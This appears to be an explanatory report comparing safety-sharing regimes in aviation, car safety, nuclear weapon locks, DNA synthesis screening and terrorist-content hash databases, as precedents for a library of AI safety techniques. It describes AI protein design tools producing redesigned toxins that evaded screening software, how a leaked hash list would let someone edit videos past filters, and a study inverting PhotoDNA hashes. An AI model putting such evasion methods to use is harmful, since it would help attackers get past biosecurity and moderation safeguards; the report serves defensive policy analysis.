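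CAST's analysis team studied ten of these accidents in detail. It compared its findings with earlier work, including the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation's study of more than 250 accidents and incidents, and found similar causes and remedies. The team's highest priority was a better warning device. Older devices measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they could warn too late when the ground ahead rose steeply. The new ones compared the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map to detect high ground ahead.

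Several organisations helped put the device into service. The FAA had to certify it, set technical standards and write a rule requiring it. Manufacturers had to build it into new aircraft and fit it to old ones. Airlines had to maintain it and train their pilots to use it, and FAA inspectors needed guidance on how to check that they did.

Airlines had fitted the device to about 4,000 aircraft by the end of 1999. The FAA issued its final rule in March 2000, and the CAST team published its final report in June. CAST helped the industry agree that this remedy should come first, though it neither invented the device nor started its spread. It may have influenced the early adopters, because it sent out some urgent recommendations before the report. The FAA's rule then covered airlines that might otherwise have delayed fitting the device, which matters most if safety depends on the least careful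 participant, as in Varian's model.

FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how pilots later reported warnings that seemed wrong or too cautious, and were starting to pay less attention to them. Using data that airlines had volunteered, analysts worked out why the device sounded when the aircraft was in no danger. CAST adopted two further enhancements to deal with the causes, and reports of nuisance alerts fell. An AI developer could have a similar problem with a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, and the filter's entry in a library would need the same kind of revision.

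### Public methods, private adoption records

CAST's enhancements are public, and other countries have used them. By 2007 China had committed to 27 of them, and more than 12,000 pilots from countries in the Americas had received training based on the work on approach and landing.

An FAA order published in the Federal Register as *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005) keeps confidential any records of whether an airline has adopted a safety enhancement, how it did so and what happened. Companies feared that others would use the records for purposes other than safety. The FAA can still publish summaries that don't identify anyone. This is a form of tiered access, since everyone can read the enhancements but few people can see which airlines have failed to adopt them.

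Not every airline answers the FAA's questionnaires, even though the answers are confidential. FAA's *Supporting Statement*, from about 2017, describes voluntary questionnaires for 65 airlines, each taking around 40 minutes. Only 20 airlines had returned any. In 2020 the FAA announced plans to seek approval to renew the programme, and FAA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) states that answering would remain voluntary. The questionnaires alone therefore can't give CAST a reliable figure for adoption, although it also receives flight data from most of the industry.

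An airline can decline a particular enhancement, but it will have trouble ignoring the risk it addresses. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST has identified, and may watch an airline more closely if it hasn't.

CAST is now part of the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which also includes groups for helicopters, private aircraft and drones, as Commercial UAV News' *The New Drone Safety Team* reports. Companies can use a shared registry to submit problems that affect several parts of the industry. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would keep each submission confidential until the team had validated it and approved its release, and would keep adoption records confidential indefinitely.

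### How much of the improvement CAST can claim

Whether CAST reached its 80 percent target depends on the measure. AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* cites a 65 percent fall in the US airline accident rate over ten years. CAST's analysts used their effectiveness scores to estimate that its work had reduced risk by 73 percent by late 2007. The FAA reports that fatality risk, which gives more weight to accidents that kill a larger share of the people on board, fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. CAST's next target was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025.

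The FAA attributes the 83 percent drop in risk to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Flying was also becoming safer before CAST existed. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight has fallen by about half in each of the past five decades. At that rate, US risk would have halved over the ten years. It fell to 17 percent of its starting level, about two thirds below the trend, and CAST would share the credit for that extra drop with the other factors the FAA lists.

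This comparison is rough. Some of the long-term trend came from earlier efforts to share safety methods, and the United States may not have followed that trend. GAO found that the fatal accident rate for large US airlines had barely improved for three decades, which would make the later fall more impressive. But CAST began after an unusually bad period. The 841 deaths in those 30 months were nearly half of the 1,756 that GAO counted in US commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997, so some improvement was likely whatever anyone did.

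Fatal accidents are also too rare to show which enhancements worked. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) records 65 accidents over 23 years, with a combined fatality risk equal to 13.9 full planeloads. A single crash that killed everyone on board would account for about 7 percent of that total.

GAO recommended measuring events that tend to precede crashes and happen more often than crashes do. For engines that break apart in flight, CAST's team chose two such measures, the rate of serious break-ups (about 0.9 per 10 million departures) and the rate at which inspectors find cracks in engine parts (an estimated one per 25,000 inspections). Even with these measures, GAO expected it to take two to five years to learn whether better inspections were working. CAST probably made flying safer, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the 83 percent is due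 to CAST.

### Volvo's seat belt and crash library

NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, published an account of these aviation programmes in 2016. The best-known example of sharing between car makers is much older and began with a single company.

In 1959 Volvo introduced a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. A lap belt lets the upper body swing forward in a crash. Bohlin's belt also crossed the chest to hold the body in place, and it fastened beside the hip so the wearer could buckle it with one hand. Volvo patented the design and, by its own account, let other car makers use it for free.

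The patent described the belt in enough detail for competitors to copy it, as patents must, but it also gave Volvo the right to stop them. By giving up that right, Volvo made the design close to a public good. In 1967 Bohlin published an analysis of about 28,000 crashes in Sweden, in which no belted occupant died at speeds below 60 miles per hour, while people without belts died at every speed. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit somewhat, because people who choose to wear a belt may also drive more carefully. Official US estimates are that belts reduce the risk of death by about 45 percent for people in the front seats of cars.

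Other manufacturers adopted three-point belts, but laws did much to spread them. The United States required lap and shoulder belts in the front outer seats of new cars from 1968, yet only about 14 percent of Americans in front seats wore belts in the early 1980s. The Australian state of Victoria had made wearing a belt compulsory in 1970. New York became the first US state to do so for adults in 1984. By the late 2010s, about 90 percent of Americans in front seats wore belts.

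Volvo estimates that the belt has saved more than a million lives. Only some of those can be credited to the free patent, because seat belt laws also removed obstacles to adoption. Car makers might also have developed a good alternative if Volvo had enforced its rights, since two American inventors had patented another three-point belt in 1955.

In 2019 Volvo published a digital library of its crash research as part of its Equal Vehicles for All (E.V.A.) project. Volvo's researchers had been investigating real crashes since the 1970s and had data on more than 40,000 cars and 70,000 people. The project drew attention to differences in how crashes injure men and women, because car makers had traditionally tested cars with dummies modelled on men. Women have a higher risk of whiplash, for example, and Volvo had used its research on the injury to design a seat that supports the head and back.

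The library mainly contains research papers. An engineer can learn from them which injuries to prevent and why they happen, but still has to design and test a seat for a different car. It is hard to tell who has used the library, because a manufacturer that improves a seat after reading a paper has no need to tell anyone. No law requires car makers to apply the findings, whereas the belt laws did require them to use Bohlin's design.

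### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange is modeled on aviation, and OpenAI has also cited airlines as a precedent. But airlines and car makers have several advantages that AI developers lack.

Airlines fly many aircraft of the same few types, and they can install the same certified model of terrain-warning device in thousands of them. A seat belt design needs only modest changes to fit another car. AI models differ from one another and change with each version, so a developer that adopts a safeguard would have to repeat more of the testing than an airline or car maker would.

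Aviation accidents are also hard to hide. Investigators examine the wreckage and publish what they find, which gave CAST ten well-documented crashes to start from. When a chatbot helps someone plan a crime, the developer may be the only one with a record of the conversation.

Regulators can require a method once the evidence is good enough, as the FAA did with terrain warning systems and governments did with seat belts. If these methods had only been published, more aircraft and cars would probably have gone without them.

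Finally, publishing a terrain-warning method doesn't make terrain more dangerous. Aviation has adversaries, such as hijackers and bombers, but the accident data CAST used to set its early priorities excluded all security-related events. CAST's results are therefore better evidence for sharing ways to prevent accidental AI failures than for publishing the details of a filter that attackers want to get past.

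## Sharing nuclear safety devices with a rival state

In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about a lock that prevents the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They did so even though the two countries were preparing for nuclear war with each other and each wanted to learn how the other's weapons worked. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons under firm control.

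### What the locks were for

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code. A government can station a weapon with troops abroad and withhold the code until it decides to let them use it.

American interest in the locks grew out of worries about nuclear weapons in Europe. Chet Holifield, who chaired the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), complained at a secret hearing that the United States had only token custody of some of these weapons and that allied troops effectively controlled them. He feared sabotage or a revolt by colonels.

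President Kennedy ordered locks in June 1962 for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who described four possible purposes for the locks: stopping a mentally disturbed person, satisfying the legal requirement for American control, preventing troops from using a weapon without orders in a crisis, and making a stolen weapon useless. Wiesner expected the available locks to be "probably decisive" against a disturbed person and to deter troops from acting without orders, but they could not guarantee that a seized weapon would be unusable.

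General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not want the locks everywhere. He told the committee that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device rushed into service. If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters, troops might have weapons but no way to get the codes to unlock them.

The protection also depends on who holds the code. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later said that the US Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at all zeros until 1977 because commanders feared that real codes might not arrive in time. The Air Force has disputed this account. If Blair was right, the United States got little benefit from the locks on those missiles during that period.

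### What American officials told Moscow

In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's chief lawyer, publicly described American precautions against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons at an arms control conference in Michigan, hoping that the Soviet Union would take similar steps. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that the United States shared basic designs for the locks on its weapons in this period. They say it could do so because both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

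American officials kept the detailed engineering secret, and it remains classified. A full account of how a lock disables a weapon would reveal something about the weapon and might help a thief get past the lock.

The two governments returned to the subject in 1971, when each promised to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The agreement let each side choose its methods. The Soviet Union developed similar locks, but it is hard to tell how much American advice contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep generals from acting alone.

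### Ding's explanation

The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union but later refused to share it with China. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the difference depends on how complex the technology is. One government can explain a simple device to another in general terms, but sharing a complex device also requires tacit knowledge (practical know-how). Engineers from the two countries then have to work together, ask each other questions and perhaps visit each other's laboratories, and in doing so they may reveal how their own weapons work.

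Ding compares American decisions about four countries. Each decision also has other possible explanations:

| Country | What sharing required | What the United States did | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | An outline of a simple lock | Shared the basic idea | Fear of an unauthorised Soviet launch |
| China, 1990s | Details of advanced locks | Refused a Chinese request | Suspicion of Chinese espionage |
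| Russia, 1990s | Long contact between weapons laboratories | Cooperated widely on nuclear safety and security | Fear of theft after the Soviet collapse |
| Pakistan, after 2001 | Details of advanced locks | Gave other security equipment and training | Legal limits, and Pakistani distrust |

The United States shared information about its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the 1960s but refused China's request in the 1990s. This is consistent with the idea that a safety device is easier to share when it is separate from the weapon. Engineers could add the early locks to existing weapons, but Wiesner had already recommended in 1962 that future weapons have the lock built in. By the 1990s, explaining an American lock meant explaining part of an American warhead, and the Clinton administration refused because this would have revealed too much about weapon design. However, the two decisions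 were three decades apart, so other changes may also help explain the different outcomes.

Russia and China make a better comparison because both decisions date from the 1990s. American and Russian scientists worked together on complex problems, which suggests that a rival can receive tacit knowledge if the laboratories trust each other enough. But the United States also had an unusually urgent reason to help Russia, whose government was struggling to pay the people who guarded its nuclear material, so the comparison can't separate the effect of trust from that of urgency.

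Pakistan is the weakest case for the argument. American officials concluded that the law prevented them from sharing the locks. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch that would let the United States disable their weapons. Even a very simple device might have faced both objections.

Other cooperation with China gives the argument some support. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes how the United States and China began to cooperate on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) recounts Stanford University's work with Chinese nuclear experts between 2014 and 2020 on subjects including security against nuclear terrorism. People can work on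 most of these subjects without discussing warhead design.

Even this safer kind of cooperation can break down. The two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing about ten years ago, but NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from both countries still meet, most recently in July 2026. Guarding nuclear material did not become more complex in that time, so politics is the more likely cause. Ding's argument therefore seems more useful for predicting which technologies a state can safely share than whether it will share them.

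### Whether safer weapons invite more risk

Helping a rival control its weapons could backfire if the rival then handles them less cautiously. Suppose a lock cuts each weapon's chance of unauthorised use by 75 percent, and the rival responds by putting four times as many weapons within reach of its troops. The total risk of unauthorised use is unchanged, and the troops now have more weapons to use in a war.

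Some evidence supports this worry. Locks made it easier for the United States to spread its weapons across Europe while keeping control of them. But many of those weapons were already there when Kennedy ordered the locks, so the locks also reduced an existing danger.

The effect of sharing a lock depends on how the recipient already keeps its weapons. The Soviet Union had a large arsenal ready for use, and a lock could make it safer even if nothing else changed. Analysts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads separately from its missiles in peacetime, which is itself a strong protection against unauthorised use. A reliable lock might have encouraged Pakistan to keep complete weapons ready to fire. Similarly, an AI developer could use a new filter to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

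### Which AI safety work rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They define cooperation broadly, so that it covers governments pursuing the same goal separately as well as joint projects. They then consider four risks:

- The work could advance AI capabilities in general, as some safety research does.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leading country.
- It could expose other secrets. A study of how AI might attack a country's computer networks, for example, might require details of those networks.
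- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They judge how serious each risk would be in four areas. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and good practice. Infrastructure includes computing power and software for safety research. Evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

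| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

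Protocols are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly contain what every party already knows. Governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, for example, without revealing anything about their models. The main danger is that a country will push for standards that favour its own companies.

Verification is also well suited to cooperation between rivals, because the parties can agree in advance which claims to check. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may also see its security systems. A partner who helps design the checking method could also hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying people who find flaws.

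Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to get a model's best performance, and their methods may help a rival improve its own models. For instance, asking a model to think step by step is useful in testing and also improves its results on many tasks. The risk also depends on the subject of the test, since testing whether a model can help build a weapon may require secret expertise, while testing whether it gives false or biased answers usually doesn't.

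Infrastructure is risky because it has many uses. A partner could use shared computers to train a harmful system instead of studying safety. But some infrastructure is much safer than the overall rating suggests. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, probably exposes no sensitive information. A library that judged whole areas rather than individual entries could exclude useful tools like Inspect.

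The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not based on records of past leaks or sabotage. The paper also sets aside the benefits of cooperation, which makes the ranking hard to use on its own. Protocols are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new to either side, so developers may learn few techniques from them. A common definition of an incident would still let countries compare their records. Sharing evaluations is riskier but might do more to prevent a disaster.

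### What a written entry can convey

McNaughton's speech shows how much a government can convey without joint work. Soviet officials could learn from it that the Americans considered unauthorised use a serious problem and thought they had a practical way to reduce it. Soviet engineers could then design their own lock without worrying about hidden switches, as Pakistan later did with American locks. Similarly, an AI developer that distrusts a competitor's finished filter could train its own from a published recipe.

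Other knowledge is much harder to write down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. The successful ones had all been in contact with people who had already built a working laser, some of whom hadn't realised which details mattered.

Software is easier to pass on than a laser, because a developer can copy a program exactly and run the original tests. Bucknall and colleagues find that China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, so some know-how already passes between people in the two countries. But developers still need judgement to choose good training examples, recognise a misleading test result, and work out why a safeguard that succeeded on one model fails on another. Many of these problems only arise once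 someone tries to use the technique.

Engineers can answer some of these questions without working side by side. In the early 1970s, the United States wanted to help France, an ally, with its nuclear locks, but the law limited what it could share. So French scientists described their own work, and American scientists told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans called this "negative guidance". A library could do something similar in public by letting developers describe where a technique failed and the technique's authors reply.

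Sharing would work best for techniques that developers can explain without revealing much about their models. An input filter resembles an early lock, because a developer can add it to an existing system. A new training method is more like a later lock. To explain it well enough for others to use, a developer might have to reveal training data and methods that it wants to keep from competitors. A rival's engineers could learn still more by working on it with the developer.

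## Shared defences with restricted access: DNA screening and hash databases

DNA manufacturers check customers' orders for genes that could help someone make a weapon. Online platforms check uploads against a shared list of known terrorist material. In both industries, companies want their competitors to have the defence, because a criminal whom one company turns away can try another. They also keep parts of it from the public, because a criminal who studied it might learn to get past it.

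### How DNA screening works

A scientist who wants to study a protein usually orders DNA that encodes it, and a manufacturer ships the DNA within days. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* points out that an order reveals what the customer wants and who the customer is. Manufacturers check both. Their software flags orders that are too similar to genetic sequences from known toxins and dangerous organisms.

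Competing manufacturers agree on good practice through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which has more than 40 members in 10 countries. Governments list the toxins and organisms they control but not the matching sequences, so someone has to decide which sequences the screening software should flag. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the IGSC curates a shared database of sequences and in 2025 created a separate consortium to draw up a list with a wider group of experts.

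Suspicious orders are very rare. In Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025), James Diggans, who chairs the IGSC, says his company, Twist Bioscience, has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. Manufacturers therefore can't judge their software by counting the criminals it stops, so they have to test it with simulated orders.

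### A flaw in the screening software

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether AI could hide a toxin from this software. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AI design tools can propose a different sequence of amino acids that should fold into nearly the same shape, so software that looks for similar sequences may miss it.

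Wittmann generated thousands of redesigned versions of the poison ricin. Twist and another large manufacturer, Integrated DNA Technologies, checked these versions with their screening software, which let them through. The researchers then had to decide whom to tell. Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, reasoned that they could safely tell anyone with the skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours.

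Wittmann said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. That fix might have worked only on ricin, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins, of which 62 were toxins and 10 came from viruses. They generated about 76,000 redesigns, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, and ran them through four screening tools. The team estimated which redesigns were most likely to work from computer predictions of their shapes, without making any of the proteins.

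The original tools caught nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the redesigns. Some caught hardly any, even among the redesigns most likely to work. After the fix, the tools caught about 97 percent of that group on average. Wittmann, Horvitz and their colleagues published these results in *Science* in October 2025, as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

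The team had told IGSC members about the flaw in about July 2024, when it could also tell them where to get the updated software. The flaw had stayed secret for most of a year, whereas the embargo on the PHP flaw failed after weeks. One likely reason is that far fewer organisations needed the DNA fix.

The 97 percent figure measures how often software detects a predicted threat, not how many attacks it would prevent. In the same NPR report, carried by Michigan Public, Johns Hopkins University microbiologist Arturo Casadevall says laboratory work would be an important check on the predictions, but treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening* that turning a design into enough working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the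 designs may be impossible to make in useful amounts.

A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins instead, suggested that the design tools tested may not be able to change a protein enough that the updated software misses it while keeping the protein working.

### Testing the fix again

A follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the updated software could still recognise redesigned genes cut into short pieces. The test used about 700,000 fragments from 5,505 sequences of concern and about 170,000 from 1,036 harmless sequences.

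A screening tool can fail by missing dangerous orders or by flagging harmless ones. The researchers combined both in a single score, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool classifies correctly. FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1, and a tool that is always wrong scores −1. In a test on 100 dangerous and 100 harmless sequences, a tool that catches 90 of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones scores 0.8. A second tool that catches 99 but wrongly flags 60 scores about 0.48. A manufacturer that cares much more about misses than about false alarms might still prefer the second tool, if it can check all the false alarms.

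Two of the four tools did well without changes. The third missed many dangerous fragments and the fourth raised too many false alarms, but alternate versions of both did better. The findings are reassuring, although several of the researchers work for organisations that make or use the software they tested.

The reassurance may not last. Wittmann and colleagues warn that software of this kind will stop working if AI tools become able to design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Replacement software that predicts what a sequence does is not ready for use. Diggans would like the original study repeated every six months.

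### Who can see the withheld details

Before publishing, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted full publication so that other researchers could reproduce and build on the work, while others feared that it would help criminals. The team left the most sensitive details out of the paper it submitted, but the journal's reviewers asked for them.

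The solution was tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the withheld material and gives it to approved researchers. Tessa Alexanian, its technical lead, described three tiers to Microsoft Research:

| What the tier holds | How it could help an attacker |
|---|---|
| The redesigned protein sequences | Saves the work of generating them |
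| The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | Also shows which ones escaped |
| The computer code for the whole process | Makes it easier to produce and test more |

Any researcher can apply by giving a name, an affiliation and an intended use. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and that successful applicants sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said the aim was to approve most people and to define clearly what would rule someone out. Applicants without an institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it rejected them and invites them to reply if they disagree.

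The rules also allow IBBIS to release material publicly once the risk has fallen. The project's leaders gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. These arrangements deal with a weakness of the vulnerability databases, which had to cut back when government funding became uncertain.

The restrictions make the study harder for outside scientists to check. Recalculating the 97 percent figure requires the sequences and the record of which ones the software flagged. A researcher who gets this data and finds a mistake may not be free to publish the evidence. Alexanian is also one of the study's authors, so a critic has to apply to an organisation with a stake in the result, although the expert committee should provide some protection. A critic could instead generate new redesigns with public tools, but a different result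 might only reflect a different set of proteins.

The scheme let the team publish more than it otherwise would have. Alexanian said the final paper contains much information that the December 2024 preprint left out. Scientists who design proteins had told her they found even the preprint more convincing than earlier warnings, because the earlier ones contained little data.

Agreeing on all this took far longer than fixing the software. Wittmann said the team spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. Later projects should be quicker because they can copy the arrangement, as the 2026 follow-up has already done by keeping its own sensitive data with IBBIS. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiered access to the design tools themselves, partly because controlling access also allows oversight of how people use them.

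### How hash matching works

A *hash* is a string of numbers that a computer calculates from a file to serve as its fingerprint. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they have the same video without sending it to each other. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit whose members are technology companies, runs a shared database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist material. Other organisations run similar databases for child sexual abuse material.

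GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) sets out how a match happens:

1. One company finds a terrorist video on its platform and calculates the hash.
2. If the video meets GIFCT's criteria, the company adds the hash to the database, with labels describing the content but no information about the user.
3. Someone uploads the video to a second company's platform, which calculates the hash of the upload and compares it with the database.
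4. If the hashes match, the second company sends the upload to a human reviewer, who decides what to do under that company's own rules.

GIFCT uses two types of hash. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when someone crops or compresses an image, so it can also match altered copies.

PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook made public in 2019, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. To compare two images, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count, called the distance, is 0 for identical hashes and averages about 128 for unrelated images. The software reports a match if the distance is below a limit that the company using it chooses. A higher limit catches copies with heavier edits but also produces more false matches.

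Even a low error rate matters at this scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that a platform checks 100 million uploads a day and 1,000 of them are copies of terrorist material. If the software catches all 1,000 but also wrongly matches one in a million harmless uploads, it will report about 1,100 matches a day, and roughly 100 of them, or 9 percent, will be wrong. Errors like these are why the human review in the last step is important.

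PDQ also shows how companies can share one part of a defence more widely than another. Anyone can download the program that calculates the hashes, but only approved companies can see GIFCT's list.

### The size and accuracy of GIFCT's database

At the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items (329,000 images and 79,000 videos). Members had added roughly 123,500 hashes since the previous report.

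GIFCT had 39 members by then, but its list of those using the database or connecting to it has only 23 names, including separate entries for Facebook, Instagram and their owner Meta. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025 but is not on that list. Membership figures therefore overstate how many companies use the shared defence, and the same would be true for a library of safety techniques.

The database originally covered only material from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019, after a gunman live-streamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, GIFCT began to include attackers' footage of their own violence. It later added attackers' manifestos and moved to criteria based on what the material does, such as recruiting members or threatening an attack. GIFCT says these changes help it cover a wider range of terrorism and correct a bias towards Islamist groups. The changes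 also give companies more discretion, because the criteria no longer rely on a list drawn up by someone else.

Much of the database depends on judgement. Some 92 percent of the hashes are labelled by type of behaviour, and about three quarters of those labels are for glorifying terrorist acts. A hash can show that two videos are the same but not why someone posted them. A journalist may use an extremist group's video to report on the group, and a human rights organisation may keep it as evidence of a crime.

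The legal scholar Evelyn Douek criticised such arrangements in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She argued that when companies make moderation decisions together, they can spread one company's mistake across the internet and make it harder to tell who is responsible. GIFCT replies that adding a hash never automatically removes anything from another member's platform, and that each member makes its own decision. That answer is reasonable if reviewers check each match carefully, but weaker if they are busy and trust the label. GIFCT leaves each company to decide how many reviewers to assign.

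GIFCT lets members say whether they agree with a hash's labels and whether the hash belongs in the database. The vast majority of this feedback has been positive, but only about 2 percent of the hashes have any. Members also choose which hashes to comment on, so their feedback can't be used to calculate the database's error rate. Reviewers could measure it better by checking a random sample of the original material. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* describes recommendations for making the database more accurate and transparent. GIFCT developed them with START, a terrorism research consortium, and planned to implement them during 2025.

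### Admission, audit and appeals

Unlike IBBIS, which examines a person and their purpose, GIFCT examines how a company behaves. A company that wants to join GIFCT must publicly prohibit terrorist activity, handle users' reports and appeals, regularly publish figures on the content it removes, commit to human rights, and support civil society groups that oppose extremism. It must also be interested in technical tools such as the database. GIFCT reviews the company's human rights record, and its members and board then confirm the admission.

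These conditions seem to have improved some companies' practices. In 2025, six platforms working with GIFCT's advisers made a public commitment to human rights, and three published their first transparency reports. But a platform that refuses to meet the conditions can't use the database, and terrorists may prefer to post on that platform. The proposal to share AI safety techniques only with developers that contribute had the same problem. Members can also leave, as X did in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work, although it had helped found GIFCT as Twitter.

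GIFCT's hash list is harder to audit than the IBBIS material. A researcher with access to the IBBIS material can run the sequences through screening software again, but one with GIFCT's list would see only numbers and could not tell whether a label was right. Even the company that added a hash may be unable to check it, because privacy laws can require companies to delete the original content after a time. GIFCT gives this as one reason members remove hashes.

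If a platform removes a post after a hash match, the user can appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the platform can restore the post, but the hash stays in the database until a member removes it. Another platform may then remove the same post, without the user knowing that the two decisions are connected. An applicant whom IBBIS rejects at least knows who made the decision and why.

### Costs for small companies

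GIFCT's advisers help applicants for free, for instance by drafting policies. A small platform still needs engineers to connect its systems to the database and people to review the matches.

DNA manufacturers have a stronger reason to avoid the expense of screening, because it is largely voluntary and a manufacturer that skips it can charge less. A 2024 US framework was meant to change this by requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from manufacturers that screen, but the government later began rewriting it. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks Congress to make screening compulsory.

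Free software would make such a law easier to accept. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes an automated system that is free for manufacturers and keeps orders private. The paper argues that governments that have hesitated to burden their own companies could then start regulating. This fits Varian's model, in which lowering costs for the least careful participant helps most.

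### What a leak would do

If the IBBIS material leaked, an attacker would have a set of designs and a record of which ones had escaped detection. But manufacturers could add those sequences to their lists and block them, and the attacker would still need to obtain the DNA and make a working protein from it. A leak of the code would be harder to contain, because the attacker could use it to generate new designs that were not on any manufacturer's list.

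A leak of GIFCT's hashes would let someone edit a video privately until it no longer matched any of them, then upload it. At present, that person has to test each version by posting it, which may alert the platform. After a leak, GIFCT could switch to a different type of hash, but its members would need the original files to calculate the new hashes, and they have already deleted some of those files.

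The leak might also expose the material itself. GIFCT states that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. However, in *Inverting PhotoDNA* (2021), the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network to turn hashes from PhotoDNA, a widely used perceptual hash, into recognisable thumbnail images. PhotoDNA works differently from PDQ, so the result may not apply to GIFCT's list. The possibility of recovering images is most worrying for databases of child sexual abuse material, where even a blurred copy could harm the victim again.

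## Catalogues of AI risk mitigations

Several organisations have published catalogues of ways to reduce AI risks. These are the closest thing so far to a public library of safety techniques, but most entries only name or briefly describe a measure, so a developer who wants to use one still has to work out how to implement it.

### The MIT database

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's database contains 831 mitigations from 13 documents. To find these documents, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, 2025) started with ones they already knew, followed up the references, and looked for other work by prominent people and organisations in the field. Each document had to date from 2023 to 2025 and contain a structured list of mitigations. The 13 they chose include government guidance, academic papers and a Californian bill. Two of them, one from NIST and one from the British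 government, supplied 373 of the mitigations, or 45 percent.

For each mitigation, the team recorded an identifier, a name and usually a description, copying the source's own words where possible. They sorted the mitigations from the first four documents into groups, tried the groups on a new document, and revised them when something didn't fit. After three rounds they had four categories and 23 subcategories.

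The team had planned to rely heavily on AI models for this work. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), an earlier account of the project, the models missed some mitigations, merged others and invented a few. People then had to check the whole database against the source documents.

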